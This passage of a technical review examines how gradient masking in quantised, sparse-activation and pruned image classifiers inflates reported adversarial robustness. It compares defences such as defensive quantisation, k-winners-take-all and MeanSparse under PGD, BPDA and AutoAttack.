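Adversarial training gave more believable results. Galloway and colleagues trained scaled binary and full-precision networks against 40-step PGD and tested them with FGSM at 0.3. The largest networks had similar accuracy, at 85.6% for binary and 85% for full precision. Among the smallest, the binary network reached 67% and the full-precision one 80.2%. These results fit the argument that robustness needs capacity, though FGSM is a weak test of robustness.

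### Error amplification and defensive quantisation

Lin and colleagues found that ordinary quantisation made a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 more vulnerable to adversarial attack. They rounded the network's activations and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The last row of the table shows their method, defensive quantisation.

| Accuracy | Full precision | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
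| Clean, ordinary quantisation | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.8% | 84.9% | 42.0% |
| FGSM, ordinary quantisation | 39.3% | 30.2% | 19.0% | 14.1% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| FGSM, defensive quantisation | 49.1% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% |

At 5 bits, clean accuracy is almost unchanged, but accuracy under attack has dropped by 9 points. Rounding erases small disturbances that stay within a step but enlarges those that cross a jump between steps. Lin and colleagues found that, in the first layer, 3-bit rounding shrank the effect of the attack for budgets up to about 3/255 and enlarged it beyond that. Disturbances are more likely to cross a jump in later layers because earlier layers have already amplified them.

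Defensive quantisation tries to keep the disturbance small throughout the network. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and the constant for a chain of layers is at most the product of the individual ones. Ten layers that each stretch by 1.5 could together stretch a disturbance 58-fold. To hold each factor near 1, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

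$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2,$$

where $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the matrix preserves lengths exactly.

The gains in the table are mostly against a one-step attack. Under PGD with 10 steps at 8/255, a 1-bit defensive network without adversarial training kept 4% accuracy, and an ordinary full-precision network kept 1%. Combining the method with PGD adversarial training looked more useful, raising robust accuracy from 44% to 50%. The combined model kept 86% accuracy on examples transferred from another network, so there is no sign of severe gradient masking. However, PGD with ten steps of 1/255 is a weak attack, and a better one often removes a gain of about 6 points.

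### A defence that did better under the stronger attack

Lin and colleagues also rebuilt a rival defence by Rakin and colleagues (2018), which passes activations through tanh before rounding them. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and rounded the activations of two of them to 2 bits. They then attacked the networks with white-box PGD and with black-box examples made on a separately trained VGG-16.

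| Network | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits with tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits with ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network's robust accuracy is at most 61.57%, and probably far lower, because a white-box attacker could also use the transferred images. Its apparent 20-point gain over full precision comes from looking only at the white-box column.

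The ReLU6 row suggests that tanh causes the reversal. ReLU6, which cuts activations off below 0 and above 6, shows no such reversal with the same 2-bit rounding. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.01 at an input of 3, so three layers in that flat region would shrink the gradient by a factor of about a million. The straight-through estimate doesn't correct this shrinkage because it only changes how the gradient passes through the rounding.

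### Gradient-free attacks on low-bit networks

Bernhard and colleagues tested networks quantised to 1 to 4 bits, using attacks with and without gradients. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies of four of these networks. FGSM, the basic iterative method and SPSA each had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 0.03. Carlini-Wagner and ZOO, its gradient-free relative, have no fixed budget.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
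|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| Basic iterative method | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| SPSA (gradient-free) | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| ZOO (gradient-free) | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

Quantising only the weights had almost no effect, even at 1 bit. When the activations were also binary, the basic iterative method did no better than FGSM. At the same budget, SPSA succeeded on images that the iterative method had missed, enough to lower accuracy by another 50 percentage points. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is among the clearest warning signs of gradient masking.

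ZOO's results are odder. It barely touched the 2-bit network, which the basic iterative method defeated easily. ZOO estimates each entry of the gradient by nudging one pixel value up and down by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{g(x+he_i) - g(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for that pixel value and 0 for the rest. On a staircase this goes wrong in both directions. Take the 2-bit rounding from above with $h=0.01$. At 0.40 both nudges land on the same step and the estimate is 0. At 0.495 they land on either side of a jump and the estimate is about 17. The average slope is 1. SPSA moves all the pixels at once in random directions, and Bernhard and colleagues suggest that this copes better with a rough surface.

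A gradient-free attack isn't necessarily effective against quantised activations. One that measures tiny differences may do worse than an attack that uses the straight-through estimate.

### Splitting the gradient in two

Gupta and Ajanthan found gradient masking even in networks with binary weights and ordinary activations, where rounding can't be the cause. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. The last column gives the results of the same attack from a single start after they rescaled the logits.

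| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 0.00% |
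| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 0.01% |

These networks weren't trained to be robust, so 59% accuracy after 20 restarts is suspicious. On ResNet-18, adding steps didn't strengthen the attack, and adversarial examples made on the full-precision network worked better than running PGD directly on the quantised one. Both are signs of gradient masking. Accuracy did fall as the perturbation budget grew, so the networks would have passed if that had been the only check. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this fall to PGD's random start.

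To find the fault, they split the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = \psi J, \qquad \psi = p - e_y.$$

The error signal $\psi$ is the vector of class probabilities $p$ minus a vector $e_y$ that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, $\psi$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The Jacobian $J$ has one row for each logit, containing that logit's gradient with respect to the image. If either factor is zero, the loss gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction. This happens when a saturated softmax makes $\psi$ zero or when rounding activations without a straight-through estimate makes $J$ zero.

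The singular values of $J$, which measure how strongly it stretches changes in different directions, averaged 35.3 in the ResNet-18 with binary weights, compared with 8.1 at full precision. The larger values suggest large logits and a vanishing $\psi$. But the average length of $\psi$ was small in both networks (0.006 and 0.009), so it doesn't explain on its own why PGD failed on only one of them. The signs of the gradient entries are more informative. The vector of signs has a length of about 55 when no entry is zero, but its length averaged 44 on the binary network. If saturation made the gradient zero for whole images at a time, this happened to about one image in five.

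Gupta and Ajanthan's results conflict with those of Bernhard and colleagues, whose weight-only binary networks showed no gradient masking. The most likely explanation is that the two groups quantised different layers. Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary. The last layer produces the logits, so binary weights there can inflate them directly. Gupta and Ajanthan also report that binary ImageNet networks with full-precision first and last layers and extra multipliers showed no masking, and that ordinary PGD broke them completely.

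### Choosing the temperature

The remedy is to multiply every logit by a positive constant $\beta$ before computing the loss:

$$p_i(\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta f_i(x)}}{\sum_c e^{\beta f_c(x)}}, \qquad \nabla_x L = \beta\,\psi(\beta)\,J.$$

As in the logit rescaling test, the network's predictions don't change, so an adversarial example for the rescaled network works on the original.

$\beta$ can be too large or too small. Suppose the logits are 40, 10 and 0, with the first class correct. At $\beta=1$ the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and its part of the error signal disappears. At $\beta=0.1$ the error signal is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017), which is usable and larger for the nearer wrong class. At $\beta=0.001$ it is (−0.66, 0.33, 0.33), so the attack pushes equally towards both wrong classes, although it is much less likely to reach the third class than the second. On an adversarially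 trained full-precision network, fixing $\beta$ at 0.1 weakened PGD, leaving accuracy under attack at 61.27% instead of 48.73%.

Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways to set it. Network Jacobian scaling sets $\beta$ to one over the average singular value of $J$, estimated from 100 test images. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights that gives $1/35.3$, or 0.028. It then makes sure that the correct class's probability stays at least $\rho = 0.01$ below 1. If $\gamma$ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits and there are $C$ classes, it is enough that

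$$\beta < \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{(C-1)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

For ten classes the logarithm is about 6.8. With a logit gap of 100, $\beta$ must be below 0.068, so 0.028 is small enough. With a gap of 400, $\beta$ must be below 0.017, so 0.028 is too large.

Hessian norm scaling has no $\rho$ to choose. The Hessian of the loss describes how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes, and the method picks the $\beta$ that makes it largest. It tries 100 values for each image before the first step and keeps the best one for the rest of the attack. The two-class case shows what this does. If the network is locally linear and $m$ is the logit margin, the size of the Hessian is proportional to

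$$\beta^2\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}.$$

This is zero at $\beta=0$, approaches zero for large $\beta$, and peaks where $\beta m$ is about 2.4. The method therefore rescales each image's logits so that the wrong class has a probability of about 8%. An image with a margin of 110, where cross-entropy has no gradient in 32-bit arithmetic, gets a $\beta$ of 0.022.

Jacobian and Hessian scaling both reduced the accuracy of every binary CIFAR-10 network in the paper to below 0.5% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Tuning PGD's step size did not, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero, and multiplying it by any step size still gives zero. Rescaling adds little time. Generating one FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without rescaling, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

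Rescaling also strengthens Gupta and Ajanthan's $\ell_2$ attack, whose steps shrink with the gradient. A ResNet-50 with binary weights and activations kept 0.49% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ PGD but 19.41% under the $\ell_2$ version. Rescaling lowered the $\ell_2$ figure to 6.68%.

In adversarially trained binary networks, by contrast, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by at most 2 points. Across three ways of training binary weights, the lowest robust accuracy under any attack was between 39.3% and 42.1%, compared with 47.2% for the full-precision ResNet-18. These networks' robustness is real, though binary weights seem to reduce it by 5 to 8 points.

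### What AutoAttack can repair

AutoAttack's DLR loss and FAB don't depend on the scale of the logits, so they should work where saturation is the only problem. Neither helps if $J$ is zero, and AutoAttack doesn't add a straight-through estimate by itself. Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, doesn't use gradients. It also changes pixels across their whole permitted range, which should move many activations to a different quantisation level, whereas ZOO's small changes often leave them at the same level.

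Gupta and Ajanthan ran two close relatives of these components, Auto-PGD on the DLR loss and Square Attack:

| Binary network | PGD on cross-entropy | Auto-PGD on DLR | Square Attack | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weights | 26.98% | 0.00% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, weights | 47.32% | 8.23% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, weights and activations | 8.57% | 6.32% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
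| VGG-16, weights and activations | 78.01% | 0.38% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

The DLR loss removed most of the false robustness, as expected if inflated logits caused it. Square Attack worked well on networks with ordinary activations and much worse on those with binary ones. Counting an image as robust only if it survived both attacks would give a robust accuracy of at most 6.32% on any of the four networks. The full ensemble, with nine targets and FAB, would probably lower that figure further. AutoAttack should therefore show that undefended binary networks like these are not robust, provided that the evaluator supplies the straight-through estimate. Without that estimate, the evaluation of a network with rounded activations depends entirely on Square Attack.

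Results on real hardware suggest that query-based attacks can overstate a quantised model's robustness. Huckelberry and colleagues attacked an undefended 8-bit CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 85.3%. At 8/255, the stronger of Square Attack and ZOO reduced accuracy only to 65.6%, while adversarial examples made on a copy of the model reduced it to 38%. The researchers blame gradient masking, which can't directly explain why Square Attack failed. Another possible cause is the coarseness of the 8-bit output scores, which may not change when an attack slightly reduces the margin.

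### Direct tests on quantised networks

Very few researchers have run the full AutoAttack on quantised networks, and recent papers mostly rely on other evidence. In 2026, Rehman and Shafique compared PGD run directly on their 8-bit models with adversarial examples transferred from full precision. One model's accuracy was 22.57% under the direct attack and 22.78% under the transferred one. The gradients of the version they trained with simulated rounding had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with those of the original. At 8 bits, the rounding steps are so small that the straight-through estimate hardly matters, at least for these brain-signal classifiers.

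Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning of Compressed Neural Networks*, reached a similar result for images. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 57.2% on CIFAR-10 before 8-bit quantisation and 58.1% after, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. They measured robustness only with 20-step PGD and left AutoAttack for future work. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that robustness fell slightly at lower bit-widths when training combined simulated rounding with adversarial examples.

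*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) concludes that quantisation offers some resistance, but its figures support this poorly. Under FGSM, a full-precision CIFAR-10 network kept 11.9% accuracy and its 16-bit version kept 36.7%, more than any of the coarser versions. Rounding to 65,536 levels can hardly protect a network better than rounding to two, so differences between training runs are a more likely cause. Carlini-Wagner reduced all the CIFAR-10 networks to 0.1% or less. Its changes were larger on the 1-bit network (an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.82, compared with 0.11), which the paper counts as resilience, but the attack may simply not have finished, since it ran only 25 steps per search.

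The one direct AutoAttack test among these works is older. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, quantised ImageNet networks by three methods, DoReFa, PACT and LSQ, and counted an image as robust only if it survived FGSM, three versions of PGD and AutoAttack. These are the results for ResNet-18 at the smallest of three budgets:

| Method | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
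|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReFa | 5.55% | 2.86% | 1.11% | 1.49% |
| PACT | Training failed | 4.03% | 1.94% | 1.50% |
| LSQ | 3.73% | 1.78% | 1.49% | 1.36% |

The full-precision network kept 1.30%, and at the two larger budgets every figure fell to zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that fewer bits give better robustness. The trend is fairly regular, but it spans about 4 points among networks with almost no robustness, and coarser rounding also makes the attacks' gradients less accurate. The test provides little evidence about adversarially trained networks, where a difference between precisions would matter more. The choice of attack did affect the results, as the LSQ networks held up comparatively well under FGSM and PGD but were vulnerable to AutoAttack.

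## Networks with sparse activations

Networks can also have sparse activations while keeping all their weights. Ordinary networks are already somewhat sparse in this way, because the common activation function ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Stochastic activation pruning, k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse replace many more activations with fixed values. These methods are meant as defences, not as ways to save computation, so they provide only indirect evidence about compressed models. But making activations sparse for efficiency will create the same difficulty in testing robustness, because the step that selects activations can produce misleading gradients for attacks that rely on them.

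### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, added random pruning to a trained network without retraining it. In each layer, the network draws activations at random, with replacement, and sets to zero every activation that it never draws. Larger activations have a better chance. For activation $h_j$, the chance of being picked in one draw, and the chance of surviving $r$ draws, are

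$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

The network divides each activation it keeps by $q_j$, so that the activation's average over many draws equals $h_j$. Suppose a layer has activations of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and $r=4$. The network keeps the largest 94% of the time and scales it to 4.27. It keeps each of the smallest 41% of the time and scales it to 2.42. Dhillon and colleagues set $r$ to the width of the layer and classified each image by averaging the outputs of several forward passes.

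They tested the defence on a CIFAR-10 network with an iterative attack that took steps of one pixel value, using only as many steps as the budget allowed. For the direct attack, they averaged each gradient over 10 random draws.

| Budget | Original network | With pruning, attacked directly | With pruning, using images made on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
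| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At 4/255, images made on the original network were far more effective than the direct attack. The paper's own results therefore put robust accuracy at no more than 50.8%, even with only four attack steps. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the direct attack, which is reasonable but also means that the direct attack was a poor measure of robustness. They estimated that a better average, using 1,000 draws for a batch of 512 images, would take about six hours on eight graphics processors.

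Athalye and colleagues also averaged over 10 draws but ran the attack for many more steps. They reported a robust accuracy of 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, or about 8/255. Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explained that this attack had broken a faulty copy of the defence. Carlini wrote the copy and left out the averaging over forward passes, so he had to double $r$ to bring clean accuracy back to about 83%. In the example above, doubling $r$ raises the smallest activations' chance of being kept from 41% to 66%, so the copy was much less random than the real defence.

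Against the correct version, the same attack's targeted success rate stayed below 50% even after more than 10,000 steps. The earlier finding that 10 draws are enough therefore holds only for the faulty copy.

Dhillon and Carlini next tried adversarial examples made on the original network, and 70% of them reached their target class. This led them to use BPDA, running each image through the network with pruning but computing the gradient as if the network had dropped nothing. Robust accuracy fell to 0.1% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

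The original network is a good substitute because pruning doesn't change the average of each activation, and a backward pass through the original network has no sampling noise. The random choices in pruning depend on the image, because changing a pixel changes the activations and therefore their chances of survival. EOT assumes no such dependence and computes gradients with the draws held fixed, so it leaves out this effect no matter how many draws it averages. This may be part of the reason the original attack failed. The rand version of AutoAttack averages 20 draws in the same way, so it would probably overstate this defence's robustness too.

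Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both papers had released their code. They warn that BPDA often makes an attack weaker, because it follows a gradient known to be wrong.

### k-winners-take-all

k-winners-take-all involves no randomness. In place of ReLU, it keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, mostly kept 10% or 20% of each layer, an activation sparsity of 90% or 80%. This is the defence on which AutoAttack's four components disagreed so widely.

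Suppose a layer has activations of 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10, and $k=2$. The network keeps 0.90 and 0.52. If a tiny change to the image raises the third activation to 0.53, the network keeps the third instead of the second. If the next layer multiplies the second activation by 2 and the third by −2, their combined contribution jumps from 1.04 to −1.06. With ReLU, it would have moved only from 0.02 to −0.02.

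Xiao and colleagues wanted the network's output to jump whenever the set of winners, the activations that a layer keeps, changes. Between jumps the network is linear and has an ordinary gradient, but that gradient holds only until the next jump. They proved that, in a layer with random weights, the jumps become denser as the layer gets wider. Keeping fewer activations also makes each jump larger, because the activations that swap places are larger. Training still works because it averages the loss over many images, and a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few of them.

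They argued that BPDA would fail against their defence. They knew of no smooth substitute for the whole network, and an approximate one would add new errors at every layer. On CIFAR-10, they reported these worst-case results for a ResNet-18 at a budget of 0.031:

| Training | ReLU | 10% winners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 55.0% |

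Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial examples made on other networks. These examples were less effective than white-box attacks, and Xiao and colleagues took this as evidence against the usual kind of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues object that transferred examples are weak unless the two models are nearly identical. Even the best transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues didn't try any attack that searched using the model's own scores, and they ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts.

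Croce and Hein tested a different network, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. Each attack's result fits the way it handles the jumps:

- **Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 39.99%.** Its large first steps cross many jumps, so it can find some errors by trying many points, even when the gradient is a poor guide.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD on DLR left 32.34%.** Its nine runs visit more points. Aiming at particular classes didn't seem to help, since five untargeted runs left 31.27%. Among the 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this was the only one on which the untargeted version did better.
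- **FAB left 79.28%, so it found no adversarial examples at all.** Its prediction of where the class boundary lies fails as soon as the winners change. Without a budget, it can also end up far from the image, where an error doesn't count.
- **Square Attack left 20.44%.** The jumps don't mislead it, and they may even help, because each of its 5,000 queries has a chance of landing on a favourable one.

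The four attacks together left a robust accuracy of 18.50%, so the gradient attacks broke 194 images that Square Attack had not. Square Attack's search is partly random, so repeating it should break more images. This fits the drop to 7.40% on RobustBench after 30 restarts of the attack.

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack to handle the jumps. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin close to individual images and saw that it stayed roughly constant at one level before jumping to another. The gradient describes only the slope within a level, so it doesn't show the attacker in which direction high levels are more common.

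Averaging the loss over nearby points can show which changes to an image raise it, even when the slope at each point is zero. Suppose the loss near an image is either 1 or 3, and brightening a pixel raises the share of nearby points with a loss of 3 from 30% to 70%. The slope at any single point is zero, but the average loss rises from 1.6 to 2.4. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope of this average from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255, at each of 100 steps. This took two million perturbed copies per image, compared with about 9,700 passes for all of AutoAttack.

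They attacked two of the ResNet-18 networks with 10% winners. Robust accuracy fell from a published 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. As RobustBench points out, the 0.16% comes from a different network than the DenseNet's 18.50% and 7.40%, so it doesn't show how much further the DenseNet's accuracy would fall.

Adding k-winners-take-all seems to have made the adversarial training ineffective. With ReLU, the same architecture kept 43.6% accuracy under the original tests, and ordinary adversarially trained networks usually lose only a few points under stronger attacks. The likely cause is that the attack used during training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

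### MeanSparse

MeanSparse masks a much smaller part of the gradient. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start with an adversarially trained network and leave its weights alone. They pass the training set through it once to find the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, and then insert this operation before every activation function:

$$a' = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

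The differences from the mean become sparse, so the values themselves need not be zero. For example, with a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and $\alpha = 0.25$, every value from 0.25 to 0.75 becomes 0.5, while a value of 0.76 stays unchanged. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but are useful to an attacker.

The operation has a slope of zero inside the band and 1 outside it. If the values followed a bell curve, about 20% would lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean and pass back no gradient. The attacker would still receive the gradient through the other 80%, so Auto-PGD should work almost as well.

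Under AutoAttack at 8/255, MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. Both results were records at the time.

Amini and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and looked for the one that gave the highest robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy nearly unchanged. On two CIFAR-10 models, accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss peaked at $\alpha=0.25$. This method can't distinguish a value that makes the network more robust from one that hides the gradient more effectively.

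They acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients and that this could explain its gains against white-box attacks. They therefore ran further checks, mainly on a smaller adversarially trained ResNet-18. With $\alpha = 0.20$, the results were:

| Attack at 8/255 | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 57.37% | 60.30% |
| PGD with 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% |
| Adaptive PGD | 51.56% | 53.56% |
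| Auto-PGD on both losses | 49.12% | 50.37% |

Although Square Attack uses no gradients, a gain against it is weak evidence of real robustness. It left the unmodified network's accuracy 8 points higher than Auto-PGD did, and the robust accuracy depends on the images that only a gradient attack can break.

The adaptive attack added a penalty to the PGD loss for changing any value that MeanSparse would flatten:

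$$L(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\sum_i \big\|m_i\odot(z_i - z_i^{\delta})\big\|.$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^{\delta}$ are the inputs to the $i$-th MeanSparse operation before and after the attack, $m_i$ marks the values inside the band, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to steer the attack away from changes that the network would erase. But it doesn't restore the missing part of the gradient, and it discourages pushing a value out of the band, which may be necessary for the attack to succeed. The adaptive attack also left robust accuracy at 53.56%, about 3 points higher than ordinary Auto-PGD did on the same network, so it couldn't show that the standard evaluation was strong enough.

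Other common signs of gradient masking were absent. The ResNet-18's accuracy under Auto-PGD fell steadily as the budget grew, from 50.37% at 8/255 to 13.41% at 16/255, and Square Attack never did better than the gradient attacks. Popovic and colleagues had already warned against treating the absence of such signs as proof that a defence doesn't depend on masking.

The obvious remedy is BPDA, most simply with a slope of 1 inside the band. The attack can then keep pushing a value towards the edge of the band, where it starts to affect the output. RobustBench lists results for both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA on two CIFAR-10 models, and RobustBench has one for CIFAR-100:

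| Base model | Base, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, with BPDA | Apparent gain | Gain after BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% | +2.11 | −0.42 |

MeanSparse's gain disappears on all three models. The base models have no flattened band, so BPDA would not strengthen an attack on them, and the comparison isn't unfair to MeanSparse. MeanSparse may also reduce robustness, but this is less certain. Chance could explain a deficit of 0.4 or 0.6 points, depending on how often the two models disagree, but 2.13 points on 10,000 images is probably a real loss. One possible cause is the edge of the band, where a tiny change to a value makes the output jump by $\alpha\sigma$.

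Amini and colleagues also reported gains of 2.56 points on ImageNet and 2.31 points on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_2$ norm. They measured both gains using AutoAttack without BPDA, so neither is good evidence of added robustness.

AutoAttack exposed most of the masking in k-winners-take-all because Square Attack did far better than the gradient attacks. MeanSparse weakened the gradient attacks only slightly, and they remained well ahead of Square Attack, so no attack in the ensemble compensated for the loss and no warning appeared. AutoAttack overstated robustness by 2.2 to 3.1 points on the three models. This error is small compared with the collapses of earlier defences, but larger than the gains that Amini and colleagues claimed. Only 3.0 points separate the first and fifth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so an error of this size can decide which model ranks first.

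## Networks with pruned weights

Pruning leaves correct gradients for an attack to follow. Before the activation function, each output $z_i$ of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs $a_j$, so its slope with respect to one input is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial a_j} = m_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}.$$

With weights of 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 and the mask (1, 0, 1, 0), the slopes of the output with respect to the four inputs are 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. The zeros are accurate because the output stays the same however far the second or fourth input moves. A rounded activation also has a zero slope, but its output changes once the input moves far enough. An attack on a pruned network therefore needs no BPDA or straight-through estimate.

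Deleting weights does not itself create an obstacle to an attack, but an attack can still fail on a pruned network for the same reasons it can fail on any network. The logits may be large enough to saturate cross-entropy, or the network may also use rounded activations. If a published robust accuracy for a pruned network is too high, the attack probably used a weak loss, too few steps or too few starts.

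### Claims that pruning alone gives robustness

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, argued that moderate pruning makes a network more robust and heavy pruning makes it less so. They began with a linear classifier for two classes. Let $w$ be its weights, $t$ its accuracy, and $\mu_{+1}$ and $\mu_{-1}$ the average correctly classified image of each class. Let $r_2$ be the average $\ell_2$ distance to the class boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, and $r_\infty$ the robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$. Then

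$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_\infty \le \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})}{\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}.$$

Pruning lowers $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, so Guo and colleagues associate sparsity with $\ell_\infty$ robustness but not with $\ell_2$ robustness. But the second formula gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and raising that bound doesn't mean the classifier gets any closer to it.

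Their argument for deep networks uses the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two logits. Within a chosen radius, a perturbation can't change the decision if it is shorter than the logit gap divided by this constant. They proved that an upper bound on the expected constant falls as random pruning removes more weights. The proof doesn't cover the logit gap, which pruning can shrink too. If pruning halves both, the guaranteed distance stays the same. A network with no weights left has a Lipschitz constant of zero but no robustness.

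The experiments are also inconclusive. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) reports that Guo and colleagues attacked normally trained networks with FGSM, another $\ell_\infty$ attack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and found that the sparse networks consistently did better under FGSM. Merkle and colleagues object that Guo's group tried only one budget and one pruning method.

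Jordao and Pedrini (2021) proposed pruning as a defence in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*. They removed filters or layers from normally trained networks, fine-tuned the remaining network on clean images, and measured accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. They also tested images with the centre blacked out and images with corruptions such as blur, neither of which is optimised to cause errors. Removing filters raised a ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM by 3.68 points and a MobileNetV2's by 0.64, but lowered a VGG16's by 2.21. Gains of this size are weak evidence of robustness, because normally trained CIFAR-10 networks often keep some accuracy under FGSM and almost none under a stronger attack.

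In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) make a similar claim with a somewhat better attack. Their method, meant to produce classifiers that work on kinds of images missing from the training data, freezes a trained network and learns which weights to keep. It favours weights that several kinds of training images push in the same direction. They tested a ResNet-50 on PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, holding out one style each time. The attack, PGD, took 5 steps at the two smallest budgets and 10 at the others, with each step half the budget.

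| PGD budget | Dense, training styles | 80% sparse, training styles | Dense, new style | 80% sparse, new style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.98% | 96.19% | 84.37% | 85.20% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04% | 91.37% | 61.67% | 75.87% |
| 2/255 | 35.52% | 69.32% | 24.38% | 46.24% |
| 4/255 | 15.67% | 40.67% | 11.69% | 21.85% |
| 8/255 | 5.66% | 12.41% | 4.44% | 4.06% |

At 8/255 neither network is robust. FGSM made the sparse network look much more robust at that budget, leaving it with 50.04% accuracy on the new style, compared with 4.06% under PGD.

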